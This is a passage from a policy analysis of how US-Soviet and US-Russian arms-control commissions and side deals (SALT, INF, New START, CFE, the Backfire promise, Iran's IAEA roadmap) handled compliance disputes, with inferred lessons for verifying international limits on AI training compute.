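The United States and the Soviet Union argued over missile counts for decades without appointing a judge. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how their treaties handled such disputes. Each government gathered its own evidence with satellites and sensors, added whatever data and inspections the treaty provided, and decided for itself whether the other was complying. It could raise concerns in a consultative commission, a standing body where officials from both countries discussed problems and looked for solutions. The commission could not rule that a country had cheated or impose penalties. If talks failed, the accuser could appeal to the other side's leaders, put up with the problem or leave the treaty.

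Later treaties set up similar bodies, including one with many members, the Joint Consultative Group for conventional forces in Europe.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The original commission opened in Geneva in 1973. It oversaw the two SALT I agreements of 1972: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. In September 1979 its American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, described its work to senators at a closed hearing. Their testimony, with some secret passages removed, appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

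The commission met at least twice a year, and either country could ask for an extra session. Either commissioner could raise any matter within the commission's remit, which covered "situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as possible violations, so a government could ask about something odd without accusing the other of cheating. On the American side, intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, officials from several departments reviewed it, and the president decided whether to raise it.

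The proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim thought this explained much of the commission's success, because Soviet officials would tolerate talk of cheating in private but not in public. But the secrecy also made it harder to reassure the American public. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that the public heard specific charges against the Soviet Union and only general assurances in reply.

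The commission spent most of its time writing procedures that turned the agreements' general terms into counting rules. For example, the Soviet Union could have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it retired older launchers. The commission decided that a new launcher counted once its submarine left for sea trials. The Soviet Union then had four months to dismantle an old one so thoroughly that restoring it would take longer than building another.

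In 1975 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to report that it was six launchers above 740, but it reported that it was 23 above. American analysts, who had known that one more submarine might have begun its trials, checked again and found that the Soviet figure was right. The Soviet count was less favorable to the Soviet Union than the American estimate, but the country was within the rules because it had already started dismantling 34 old launchers.

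The next year the Soviet Union did break the procedures, by missing the four-month deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it. They promised to finish by 1 June 1976 and agreed to an American demand that no more replacement submarines start trials until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises, although the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson wrote that they did not finish until October. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, but did not believe the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed.

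Some disputes ended when one side learned more. In 1973 the United States noticed new silos at Soviet missile bases. Missile silos would have broken the interim agreement, but Soviet officials said these were for launch-control equipment, and by early 1977 further intelligence had persuaded the Americans. Other disputes ended when the accused country changed its conduct. The Soviet Union complained that large shelters over American missile silos hid the silos from its satellites. The United States insisted that the shelters only protected against the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

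The commission could not easily supply a rule that the negotiators had failed to agree on. In 1972 the United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with much bigger ones. The Soviet negotiators would not accept a definition of a "heavy" missile, so the Americans announced their own. When the Soviet Union built the SS-19, which was heavy by that definition, the Americans complained in the commission. But as Graybeal told the senators, a unilateral statement did not bind the other side. The two governments took up the question in negotiations for the next treaty, SALT II, which included an agreed definition of a heavy missile.

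Graybeal also saw a danger in too much precision. If the ABM Treaty had given numbers for what counted as testing a radar against missiles, he said, the other side could have designed its tests around them.

Both witnesses had run the commission, and the Carter administration was asking the Senate to approve SALT II, so the hearing probably gave a favorable picture of the commission. Senator John Glenn doubted that an administration that had worked so hard to sell a treaty would be quick to report violations of it. Graybeal replied that an unanswered question would fester and do the treaty more harm.

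### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States found that the Soviet Union was breaking this rule by building one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Podvig and Woolf write that Soviet planners had chosen the site for convenience. The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and suggested a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal.

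The United States raised the radar in the commission in 1983 and made its accusation public the next year. The radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors, so its military importance was doubtful. But the Reagan administration had just announced a plan for a nationwide missile defence, which the ABM Treaty did not permit, and a Soviet violation helped it answer critics. The Soviet Union replied that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the treaty too. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in this complaint, but the United States did not drop its own.

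In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar would be poor at missile defence, but found that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty. They also doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space, and Soviet representatives had to concede this in the commission. Moscow offered at various times to stop construction or convert the radar to another use, but the Americans insisted that it be torn down. They reportedly warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START, a planned treaty to cut long-range weapons, while the radar stood. In a September 1989 letter to President Bush, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it.

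### The RS-24 and the red box

START, in force from 1994 to 2009, barred both countries from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile. A new type had to differ substantially from the old ones, so that neither country could evade the rule by renaming a missile.

Russia was retiring its old multiple-warhead missiles, and the only land-based long-range missile it still produced, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead. In 2007 it tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a serious one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have.

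The United States never formally complained. Instead, the START commission worked out how inspectors would tell the two missiles apart. A new type was supposed to have visible differences related to how it worked, and the RS-24 had none. The parties agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar and attach a red-painted box to the front of the missile's container. The box made the RS-24 comply with the letter of the treaty, though both governments seem to have known it was hardly a new missile.

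### The 9M729 and the end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In 2013 American diplomats raised concerns with Russia about its compliance, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and asked for evidence.

The dispute was difficult partly because the treaty allowed either side to test a sea-launched or air-launched missile over long distances from a fixed launcher on land, but not to then test or deploy the same missile on a mobile land launcher. The United States believed that Russia had fired the 9M729 over a forbidden distance from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile one. Russia apparently said that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. To settle the matter, the two sides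 needed to compare what each knew about those tests.

They never did. The United States said it had told Russia enough to identify the missile, but it did not publicly name the 9M729 until late 2017 or describe the alleged violation until November 2018. It showed its evidence to some NATO allies but not to Russia. The treaty's commission did not formally meet on the technical details until late 2016, and inspections had ended in 2001. Russia had its own complaints, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

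*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse "in no small part" to the failure to make full use of the commission. It recommends raising concerns early and in confidence, before a public accusation becomes policy. Graybeal told the Senate much the same in 1979.

### Does political will decide the outcome?

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | RS-24 missile | 9M729 missile |
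| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did both sides share the facts? | Yes, about the radar's position and direction | Yes | No, the US withheld its evidence |
| Was the text clear? | Mostly, though Moscow disputed "periphery" | Strict about new types, but the commission found some flexibility | Vague about how to establish a cruise missile's range |
| Did the violation matter militarily? | Probably very little | Arguably a lot | Podvig and Woolf do not say |
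| Did both sides want the treaty to survive? | Yes, by 1989 | Apparently | Both said so, but their commitment was doubtful |

Whether the two sides agreed on the facts fits these results better than military importance does. The only dispute that destroyed a treaty was the one in which they never agreed on what had happened. Military importance does not explain the results, because the violation that arguably mattered a good deal was the easiest to settle, while the dispute over a radar of little military use took six years. Podvig and Woolf accept that facts and clear wording help, but conclude that dealing with compliance is "largely a matter of a political choice" and that the parties' commitment to arms control matters most.

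This explanation can become circular. If the only evidence that two governments wanted to keep a treaty is that they settled their dispute, that wish cannot explain the settlement. The evidence has to predate the settlement or come from another source.

Krasnoyarsk provides such evidence. The radar's location and the treaty's wording were the same in 1989 as in 1983, but the Soviet Union had more to lose because Gorbachev had made disarmament a central aim and the radar was an obstacle to START. However, the congressional visit and the discussions in the commission had also weakened the Soviet defence of the radar.

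The RS-24 is weaker evidence. Podvig and Woolf infer from the fact that Washington did not pursue the matter that it chose not to, so their evidence of political will is nearly the same as the outcome. Another possible explanation is that Washington saw little point in a fight, because START had only two years left when the parties agreed on the red box.

The United States and Russia both declared their commitment to the INF Treaty throughout the dispute, so such declarations are a poor measure of whether a government wants to keep a treaty. Russia's earlier reservations about the treaty and the Trump administration's scepticism are better indicators. But wanting a treaty to survive doesn't ensure that a government will handle a dispute well. The Obama administration does seem to have wanted to save the INF Treaty, yet it insisted that Russia admit the violation before serious talks could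 begin.

The smaller disputes of the 1970s allow a rough test of how much political will matters. The same two governments, with much the same commitment to arms control, settled the question of the launch-control silos once the Americans had better intelligence. They could not settle the SS-19 question in the commission because they had never agreed on a definition. The evidence and the treaty text can explain that difference, but political will cannot. Political will seems more useful for explaining why a government attends a commission at all, or gives up something it values, than which problems the commission can solve.

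Podvig and Woolf describe their three cases, all about disputed Soviet or Russian conduct, as illustrative. They say their conclusions would also hold for Soviet and Russian complaints, but they don't test this. A long Russian complaint under the next treaty, New START, gives some idea of whether they are right.

### The American launchers that Russia kept counting

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 800 launchers and heavy bombers each, whether deployed or not. At the February 2018 deadline for meeting the limit, the United States declared exactly 800 and Russia 779, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia objected that the American total left out 56 launchers for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States said it had converted the launchers so they could no longer fire those missiles and the bombers so they could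 no longer carry nuclear weapons. Counting them would have brought the American total to 897, about 12% over the limit.

The two sides disagreed about whether converted launchers and bombers belonged in the count, but neither disputed how many there were in total. The US Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missile and bolting the covers shut. It could apparently have reversed this. The treaty did not require conversions to be permanent, and the Americans argued that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes. But the treaty did require that the other side be able to confirm the result, and Russia said that it could not. In case of doubt, the country that did the conversion had to give a demonstration, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to be convincing.

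Both readings were reasonable, and the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission had no power to choose between them. In a letter to American lawmakers, Russian officials said that they had been unable to verify the Trident conversions since 2015, and that such problems could hurt talks on extending the treaty (*Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019)). The two countries still renewed New START for five years in February 2021 (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026)). Russia kept to the treaty for about five years while maintaining that the United States was over the limit.

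The arrangement broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The commission was due to hold its first session in a year in Cairo on 29 November, but Russia called it off the day before, the Arms Control Association reported. Russian officials said the order came from the highest "political level", according to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. His foreign ministry accused the United States of a "material breach" and cited the conversions, along with Western sanctions and American support for Ukraine. The State Department replied that it had held exhibitions of the converted equipment and that Russia could examine it as the treaty allowed.

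Nothing in these accounts suggests that the conversions had changed since 2018, but the relationship between the two countries had, which supports Podvig and Woolf's argument. The cancelled meeting is also better evidence of lost commitment than anything in the RS-24 case, because it came before the suspension it helps to explain.

Without the commission and the inspections, a second count became doubtful. New START also limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, and Russia had been close to that number when it last reported. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with confidence that Russia did not go far over the limit in 2024, but says it may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Satellites could not settle this, because inspectors had counted the warheads by looking at individual missiles. Russia repeated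 that it would respect the limit and declined to discuss the matter. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, was less worried and said that both countries had stayed within the limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control specialists, suggested that a return to full implementation would let Russia raise the conversions again. Full implementation never resumed, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later, the two governments were still not discussing a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

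### What a commission for AI would need

No joint commission has yet handled a dispute about an AI limit, so everything here about how one might work is inferred from the missile treaties.

The American commissioners could compare a Soviet report with what their own intelligence had seen. A rival could not check a declared training run nearly as well from outside, so an AI commission would depend more on evidence that the accused country agreed to provide, such as a recomputation of part of the run. The commission would also need a rule about what the accuser must disclose. The 9M729 dispute suggests that an accusation should at least identify the data centre, the dates and the suspected amount of computing. A government could give those details without revealing how it got them, though its rival might infer something about its sources even from the name of a site.

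The commission should be able to write binding counting rules, as the Geneva commission did for dismantled launchers. It could decide, for instance, whether intermediate results that a developer calculates twice count towards the total. It would also need a rule for conversions. A state might limit the connections between 10,000 chips so that they can only run finished models, and then stop counting them as training chips. Engineers might be able to undo that change faster than the US Navy could restore a launch tube. The parties would have to agree beforehand how long a reversal must take, and whether the rival has to be satisfied with the demonstration of the conversion or only invited to watch it.

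American and Soviet commissioners represented governments that owned the missiles. In an AI dispute, private companies would hold most of the logs and chips, and a commissioner without legal authority to get their records might be unable to answer a simple question. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain, because a company might want to keep its secrets from its own government and domestic competitors as well as from the rival state.

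An AI commission would also have to work much faster. The Geneva commission usually met twice a year, and the question of launch-control silos stayed open from 1973 to 1977, but the training run in the earlier example took only two weeks. An AI commission would probably need permanent staff who could meet within days and a rule that both sides preserve logs and checkpoints as soon as either raises a concern.

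Even then, some disputes would take months. The nuclear treaties could survive such delays because, as Podvig and Woolf explain, the parties designed them to withstand a significant violation and still leave time to respond. A half-built radar in Siberia did not put the United States in danger while the diplomats argued. If a single forbidden training run could produce a dangerous model, negotiators would have to set the limit well below the level they feared, so that a state somewhat over the limit would not gain a decisive advantage before the commission finished its work.

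## Side deals that settle a count without settling who was right

The New START commission had no power to decide whether Russia was right about the converted American launchers and bombers. Governments can sometimes break such a deadlock with a side deal, a settlement recorded outside the main agreement in a statement, a letter or a separate arrangement. One government changes what it holds or accepts extra checks, and neither has to admit that it misread the treaty.

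### Two gaps in the Soviet figures

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) led to an unusually detailed side deal. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty on 19 November 1990, after earlier talks during much of the 1970s and 1980s had failed to produce agreement on troop counts. The treaty limited the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters they could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. When they signed, the countries exchanged lists of what they had there, and American officials saw two problems with the Soviet list.

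Between 20,000 and 40,000 Soviet weapons seemed to be missing. The Soviet Union had been pulling equipment out of the treaty's zone very quickly. According to a history of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the number of Soviet tanks, guns and armoured vehicles there fell from 141,780 in July 1988 to 63,870 in November 1990, with a drop of more than 11,000 in the last three and a half months. An intelligence estimate a few months old could have been wrong by thousands of weapons even if the analysts had counted perfectly.

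The Soviet list matched the detailed figures that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had given US Secretary of State James Baker in a letter that October, but this showed only that Moscow was consistent. Better evidence came in January 1991, when American intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of the gap to between 2,000 and 3,000 weapons. After that, the gap was no longer an obstacle to ratification.

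The other problem was that the Soviet Union had left out more than 6,000 weapons because of who held them. They belonged to the naval infantry, coastal defence units, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which ran the land-based nuclear missiles), civil defence, internal security troops and DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society. The Soviet high command had recently transferred three army divisions to the navy, and the treaty did not cover naval forces. In February 1991 Moscow accepted that DOSAAF's weapons counted, along with the security troops' tanks and guns. That left almost 5,500 weapons in dispute, according to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American government commentary on the eventual settlement.

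The other 21 countries all thought the treaty covered these weapons too. Better intelligence could not settle the dispute, because Moscow had reported the numbers itself. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told an American delegation in December that the navy's equipment might belong in some future naval treaty but not in this one. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, replied that the United States would accept that position "over my dead body!" In February Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

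Moscow offered in March to count half of the disputed weapons. The Americans refused because they and their allies wanted the Soviet Union to stop reinterpreting a treaty it had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*. The dispute was also holding up START and a summit, so Moscow had more to lose than the weapons. In late May Mikhail Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, to Washington with new terms.

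### The settlement of June 1991

The 22 countries met in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The history that FAS hosts puts the meeting in The Hague four days later, but the Soviet statement has the Vienna date. American officials had concluded they needed a practical solution that let both governments keep their readings of the counting rule. They got it in the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991).

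In the preamble, Moscow took on its obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty", so Soviet officials could still maintain that the treaty did not cover the navy's weapons. For the other countries, the drawback was that a breach of the statement would not automatically be a breach of the treaty. But a serious breach could still entitle another country to withdraw from the treaty. Moscow also said the obligations were meant to help carry out the treaty, so any country could bring a complaint to the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's commission.

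Section I capped the disputed units at the numbers that Moscow had reported for the day it signed the treaty.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Offsetting cuts elsewhere | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |

Calling these weapons "limited by the Treaty" would have conceded the American case, so the drafters invented the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories". It meant that the weapons were of a kind the treaty limited, but left open whether the treaty limited these particular ones.

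Under the offset in Section II, forty months after the treaty took effect, the rest of the Soviet forces would have to stay below the Soviet ceilings by the number of weapons that the naval infantry and coastal defence units held. The ceiling for tanks was 13,150, so if those units kept all 933 of their tanks, the rest of the forces could have 12,217. If the units gave up 100 tanks, the other forces could have 100 more. The Soviet total would be the same as if the treaty covered the navy.

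Section III required the Soviet Union to cut 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 guns, on top of the cuts it already owed under the treaty. It had to make half the tank and gun cuts inside the treaty's zone. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks was 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators, who thought it absurd to destroy half a tank, agreed to 467. The Soviet Union could also meet 753 of the armoured vehicle cuts by removing the seats on one side of each vehicle and welding in ammunition racks, which turned it into a model that the treaty did not limit.

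Moscow did better in Section IV, which let the Strategic Rocket Forces keep their 1,701 armoured personnel carriers without any offset, on the grounds that the carriers were for internal security, a use the treaty already exempted. In return, the forces could not have tanks, artillery or heavier armoured vehicles in the zone. The Americans had their own reason to accept this, since they worried about who would guard Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable.

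Section V opened the naval units to challenge inspections, in which another country can demand to visit a suspected site, but the units remained exempt from routine inspections of declared sites. Moscow also promised data on the units in as much detail as for its army, but in a "separate" report, because it did not regard them as part of its conventional forces. Soviet negotiators reserved the right to refuse an inspection in exceptional cases but accepted that systematic refusal would break the promise.

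The American commentary calls Section VI "in many ways the most important provision". Under it, all land-based equipment of the limited kinds would count, whichever organisation held it, apart from exceptions that the countries had written down. Moscow could not repeat the manoeuvre by transferring another division to, for example, the civil defence service. Section VII made the statement legally binding for as long as the treaty lasted. The other 21 countries then accepted it in identical replies, which were also legally binding.

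The Soviet Union offset 3,738 of the 5,439 weapons in the table, or 69%, after offering in March to count about half. It also accepted the Western rule for the future, but it kept its account of what the treaty had meant, its naval divisions, and the exemption for the personnel carriers. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July. The Soviet Union broke up that December, before the treaty took effect, so the settlement is better evidence of how to end a deadlock than of how rivals behave under a side deal over many years.

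### The equipment beyond the Urals

Moving weapons east of the Urals did not break the treaty, whose zone ended there, but other countries worried that the weapons might come back. The Soviet government responded in a second document of the same day, the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). It disclosed that it had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 guns across the mountains between January 1989 and the signing of the treaty. It promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 guns in the east by the end of 1995, equivalent to about a quarter of what it had moved.

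This was a political promise and used "will" where the naval statement used "shall". Moscow promised to give notice of the work and leave "sufficient visible evidence" of it, which in practice meant wreckage that satellites could photograph. It also promised not to store the remaining equipment in sets for whole military units, because soldiers could have collected such sets and returned quickly.

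Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that Washington and Moscow were settling a 22-country treaty between themselves. The complaint was fair, since the two governments had worked out the terms in private and only sometimes informed the others. The replies in Vienna partly remedied this by making every country a party to the result. But by then the other 20 could do little but accept the package or reopen a dispute that had already delayed the treaty for seven months.

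### Brezhnev's promise on the Backfire bomber

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The two governments disagreed over whether a new Soviet bomber, the Tu-22M or "Backfire", counted as heavy. American intelligence agencies differed on its range but agreed that it could just about reach the United States without refuelling and that the Soviet Union was deploying it mainly against targets in Europe and at sea.

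Each side had a reason to keep the Soviet Backfire bomber out of the treaty, according to Croker's *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study for a State Department seminar. If the plane counted, the Soviet Union would have to give up other bombers or missiles, and Leonid Brezhnev had personally assured two American presidents that it was not a heavy bomber. The Americans feared that if they insisted on counting it, Moscow would demand that American aircraft based in Europe count as well, so they looked for limits on the plane outside the treaty.

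At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Brezhnev gave President Carter a statement that the Soviet Union would not raise production of the Backfire above "the present rate". Carter asked him to confirm that this meant 30 a year, but Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer. The argument lasted until the next day, when Brezhnev confirmed the figure and complained that it was "another Soviet concession!" The official record published by the United States and Soviet Union (1979) includes Brezhnev's confirmation and Carter's reply that the United States considered the Soviet commitments essential to the treaty.

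Carter was right to insist on a number. The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983), a secret study since declassified, estimates from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union built 31 Backfires in the year to July 1978 and 22 in the next. Depending on the period used, "the present rate" could have meant either figure or one in between.

The CIA did the study because some intelligence officials suspected that Moscow was building more than 30 planes a year. Its analysts counted the planes at the factory, test centres and airfields each summer and found that the Soviet Union had built 30, 31, 31 and 30 in the four years after the summit. On a literal reading, the Soviet Union broke its promise in two of those years. But the two governments had not agreed when a year began or whether a test airframe counted, and a plane that left the factory a few weeks early could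 account for the difference.

The Senate never approved SALT II, so the promise lasted longer than any prospect of the treaty it was meant to accompany. The Soviet record may be less impressive than this suggests, because the Soviet Union may not have been able to build many more Backfires. In 1983, CIA analysts saw at least six Backfires without engines at the factory and thought a parts shortage might have slowed production.

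Brezhnev had also promised not to give the Backfire the ability to reach the United States, but this promise set no numerical limit. In August 1979 the White House told senators that any significant increase in the bomber's range or payload would be inconsistent with the Soviet statement. Moscow replied that it was not bound by American interpretations, much as it had rejected the American definition of a heavy missile in 1972.

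### Closing the file on Iran's past

In the CFE and Backfire disputes, both sides knew roughly what existed and disagreed about how to treat it. In 2015 the IAEA and Iran used a side deal for a factual dispute, over whether Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon. The agency had information suggesting that it had, which Iran denied. Iran was about to conclude its nuclear deal and wanted the old case closed.

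Iran and the IAEA signed the *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015) on 14 July, the day of the larger deal. It was mostly a timetable. Iran had until 15 August to explain itself in writing, the IAEA had a month to review the explanations and send questions, and the two would finish their meetings and visits by 15 October. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, would give the board a final assessment by 15 December. The details were in two "separate arrangements" that they kept confidential.

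One of these concerned Parchin, a military complex where the agency suspected that Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosives tests. The Associated Press published a leaked draft in August as *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran* (2015). Under the draft, Iran itself would supply photographs, videos and environmental samples, including seven from inside one building. It would use its own equipment, to the IAEA's specifications, and the agency's containers and seals. Amano could visit afterwards "as a courtesy by Iran".

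Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, objected that inspectors needed to be physically present during sampling. He also feared that Iran would expect the same terms at other military sites, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin*. Mark Hibbs and Thomas Shea, a former IAEA safeguards official, thought the agency could still reach conclusions free of Iranian manipulation. Amano (2015), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, called the arrangements technically sound. He said he was legally bound to keep them secret, as he was with hundreds of others made with other countries.

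In September the US House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 for a resolution on the confidential terms (LegiScan, *US HR411*, 2015). The majority argued in the resolution (House of Representatives, *H. Res. 411*, 2015) that a law on reviewing the Iran deal required President Obama to give Congress any side agreements, and that the review period had not begun because he had not sent these two.

The results were less favourable to Iran than the critics had expected. Iran had told the agency that the building at Parchin had always been a store for chemicals used in explosives. But the samples contained no trace of them, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), and new satellite images supported earlier evidence that a large cylinder was at the site in 2000. If Iran had been able to doctor the samples, it would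 presumably have made them fit its story. The cylinder was no longer in the building, though, and Iran had spent years rebuilding the site and scraping the ground around it. The agency judged that this work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there.

The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It also found that some of the work had continued until 2009 but had not gone beyond studies and acquiring certain technical skills. According to elEconomista's *Iran had coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons work*, Iran had said it would not carry out its side of the larger deal unless the board closed the matter. On 15 December the board noted the assessment and closed the matter without requiring Iran to accept the findings.

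The two sides then gave conflicting accounts of the outcome, as The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015) records. Secretary of State John Kerry said the assessment agreed with the American view that Iran had pursued a coordinated weapons programme until 2003. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said the agency and its board had admitted that Iran had never strayed from peaceful work. Rouhani's claim was false, but closing the file made it easier for him to make that claim to Iranians.

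The subject came back in November 2024, when the board asked for a new assessment of whether Iran had used undeclared nuclear material. In 2015 the agency had found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material for weapons work. In May 2025 it concluded that three sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and that some of the work had used undeclared material, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). By then the larger deal had mostly broken down, and in September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.

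### Do side deals reward cheating?

A party that breaks or stretches a rule and then gets a compromise does better than one that obeyed from the start. The CFE settlement had some of this effect. If Moscow had counted all its weapons in November 1990, it would have had to offset nearly 5,500. By refusing, it got the number down to about 3,700 and escaped routine inspections of its naval units. Countries have a reason to try an aggressive reading if the worst outcome is having to do what they already owed.

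However, Moscow spent seven months in a dispute that held up START, and it gave up the chance to use the same argument again. The West also had reason to compromise, because the treaty required the Soviet Union to cut its tanks in the zone from the declared 20,694 to 13,150. Refusing would have put that reduction of more than 7,500 tanks at risk over a dispute about 933. The personnel carriers that escaped the offset were a small concession by comparison, particularly as the treaty already exempted some vehicles used for internal security.

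Iran's case is harder to defend on this ground. Iran got the file closed without admitting anything, after years of altering the site that inspectors most wanted to see. The best reply is that closing the file did not clear Iran. Amano published findings that contradicted Iran's account, the American ambassador told the board that inspectors could still pursue new evidence, and the agency later did so. But evidence deteriorates while a case is closed, and an inspector who returns after nine years may find only further alterations.

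Secrecy seems to have done the Iranian arrangement more harm than good politically. Amano argued, reasonably, that countries in general would tell inspectors less if the agency published its arrangements with them. But once the draft had leaked, he could not correct any mistakes without breaking his duty of confidentiality. American politicians had to judge the larger deal without officially seeing terms that affected it. People had similar suspicions about the bargain that settled America's disputed presidential election in 1877. The CFE countries avoided this problem by negotiating in private but publishing the obligations they agreed. Governments could similarly publish who takes the samples at an inspection and who is present, while keeping the site's layout secret.

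Critics also argue that a promise outside a treaty is easier to abandon than one inside it, but the CFE statement had the same legal force as the treaty. The Backfire promise had little legal weight, yet Soviet production stayed within one plane a year of the limit. Moscow disputed the other half of Brezhnev's promise, on the plane's range, within weeks of the summit. The difference was that the production limit was a number satellites could check. This suggests that a precise promise outside a treaty can be worth more than a vague one inside it, though it is only one case and the engine shortage may explain part of the result.

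Side deals appear to suit disputes over a counting rule better than disputes over facts. The Americans and the Soviets compared figures on the 20,000 to 40,000 missing weapons until the gap shrank, and bargained only over weapons whose numbers they both accepted. If they had split the difference on the missing weapons, Moscow would have had to destroy at least 10,000 that mostly did not exist. In Iran's case, the side deal ended the board's discussion, but the two sides never agreed on the facts.

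### A side deal for military data centres

The CFE settlement could be adapted to AI chips. The following case is invented, and the step from tanks to chips is an inference.

Suppose two countries agree that each may have computing equivalent to a million H100 chips. One declares 950,000 and leaves out 100,000 in military data centres, because it reads the agreement as covering only civilian AI. Its rival thinks the agreement covers every chip, which would put the first country 5% over the limit. Both accept the figure of 100,000 for the military data centres.

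The country could issue a binding statement, outside the agreement, that its armed forces will keep no more than 100,000 "chips in the agreement's categories". It would also limit its civilian chips to a million minus the number its armed forces have, so it would have to retire 50,000 of its 950,000 civilian chips. If the armed forces later cut their stock to 80,000, civilian companies could have 920,000. The rival could demand challenge inspections of the military sites, and any chips the statement did not mention would count, whoever owned them. Neither government would have to say whether the original agreement had covered the military.

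This would settle the number of chips but not what the armed forces did with them. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's limit in about seven hours. Retiring civilian chips would not make up for a forbidden run, so the statement would need a rule like the one that let the Soviet rocket forces keep personnel carriers but not tanks. For example, the armed forces might have to limit the connections between their chips so that the chips could run finished models but not train new ones. A military that was training its own models would probably refuse.

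The country could also move chips abroad, as the Soviet Union moved tanks beyond the Urals, so the statement would have to cover data centres the country owned or rented elsewhere. Inspectors would have to check the chips' serial numbers and watch them being destroyed, because satellites can photograph a field of wrecked tanks but not 50,000 chips going through a shredder.

Before the two countries could agree on an offset, the armed forces would have to reveal how many chips they had, as Moscow had done with its naval weapons before the bargaining began. If the country refused to give a figure, or its rival believed the true figure was 200,000, the two countries would first have to settle a dispute about concealment, which an offset could not resolve.

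## Bargaining over how much doubt to accept

When a government believes that a rival has hidden something, no practical number of inspections can disprove this. The two sides have to bargain over how many inspections are enough, and so over how much doubt each will accept. Cold War negotiators failed to agree on this in two long sets of talks, although in one they came within four inspections a year of each other.

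### Three inspections or seven

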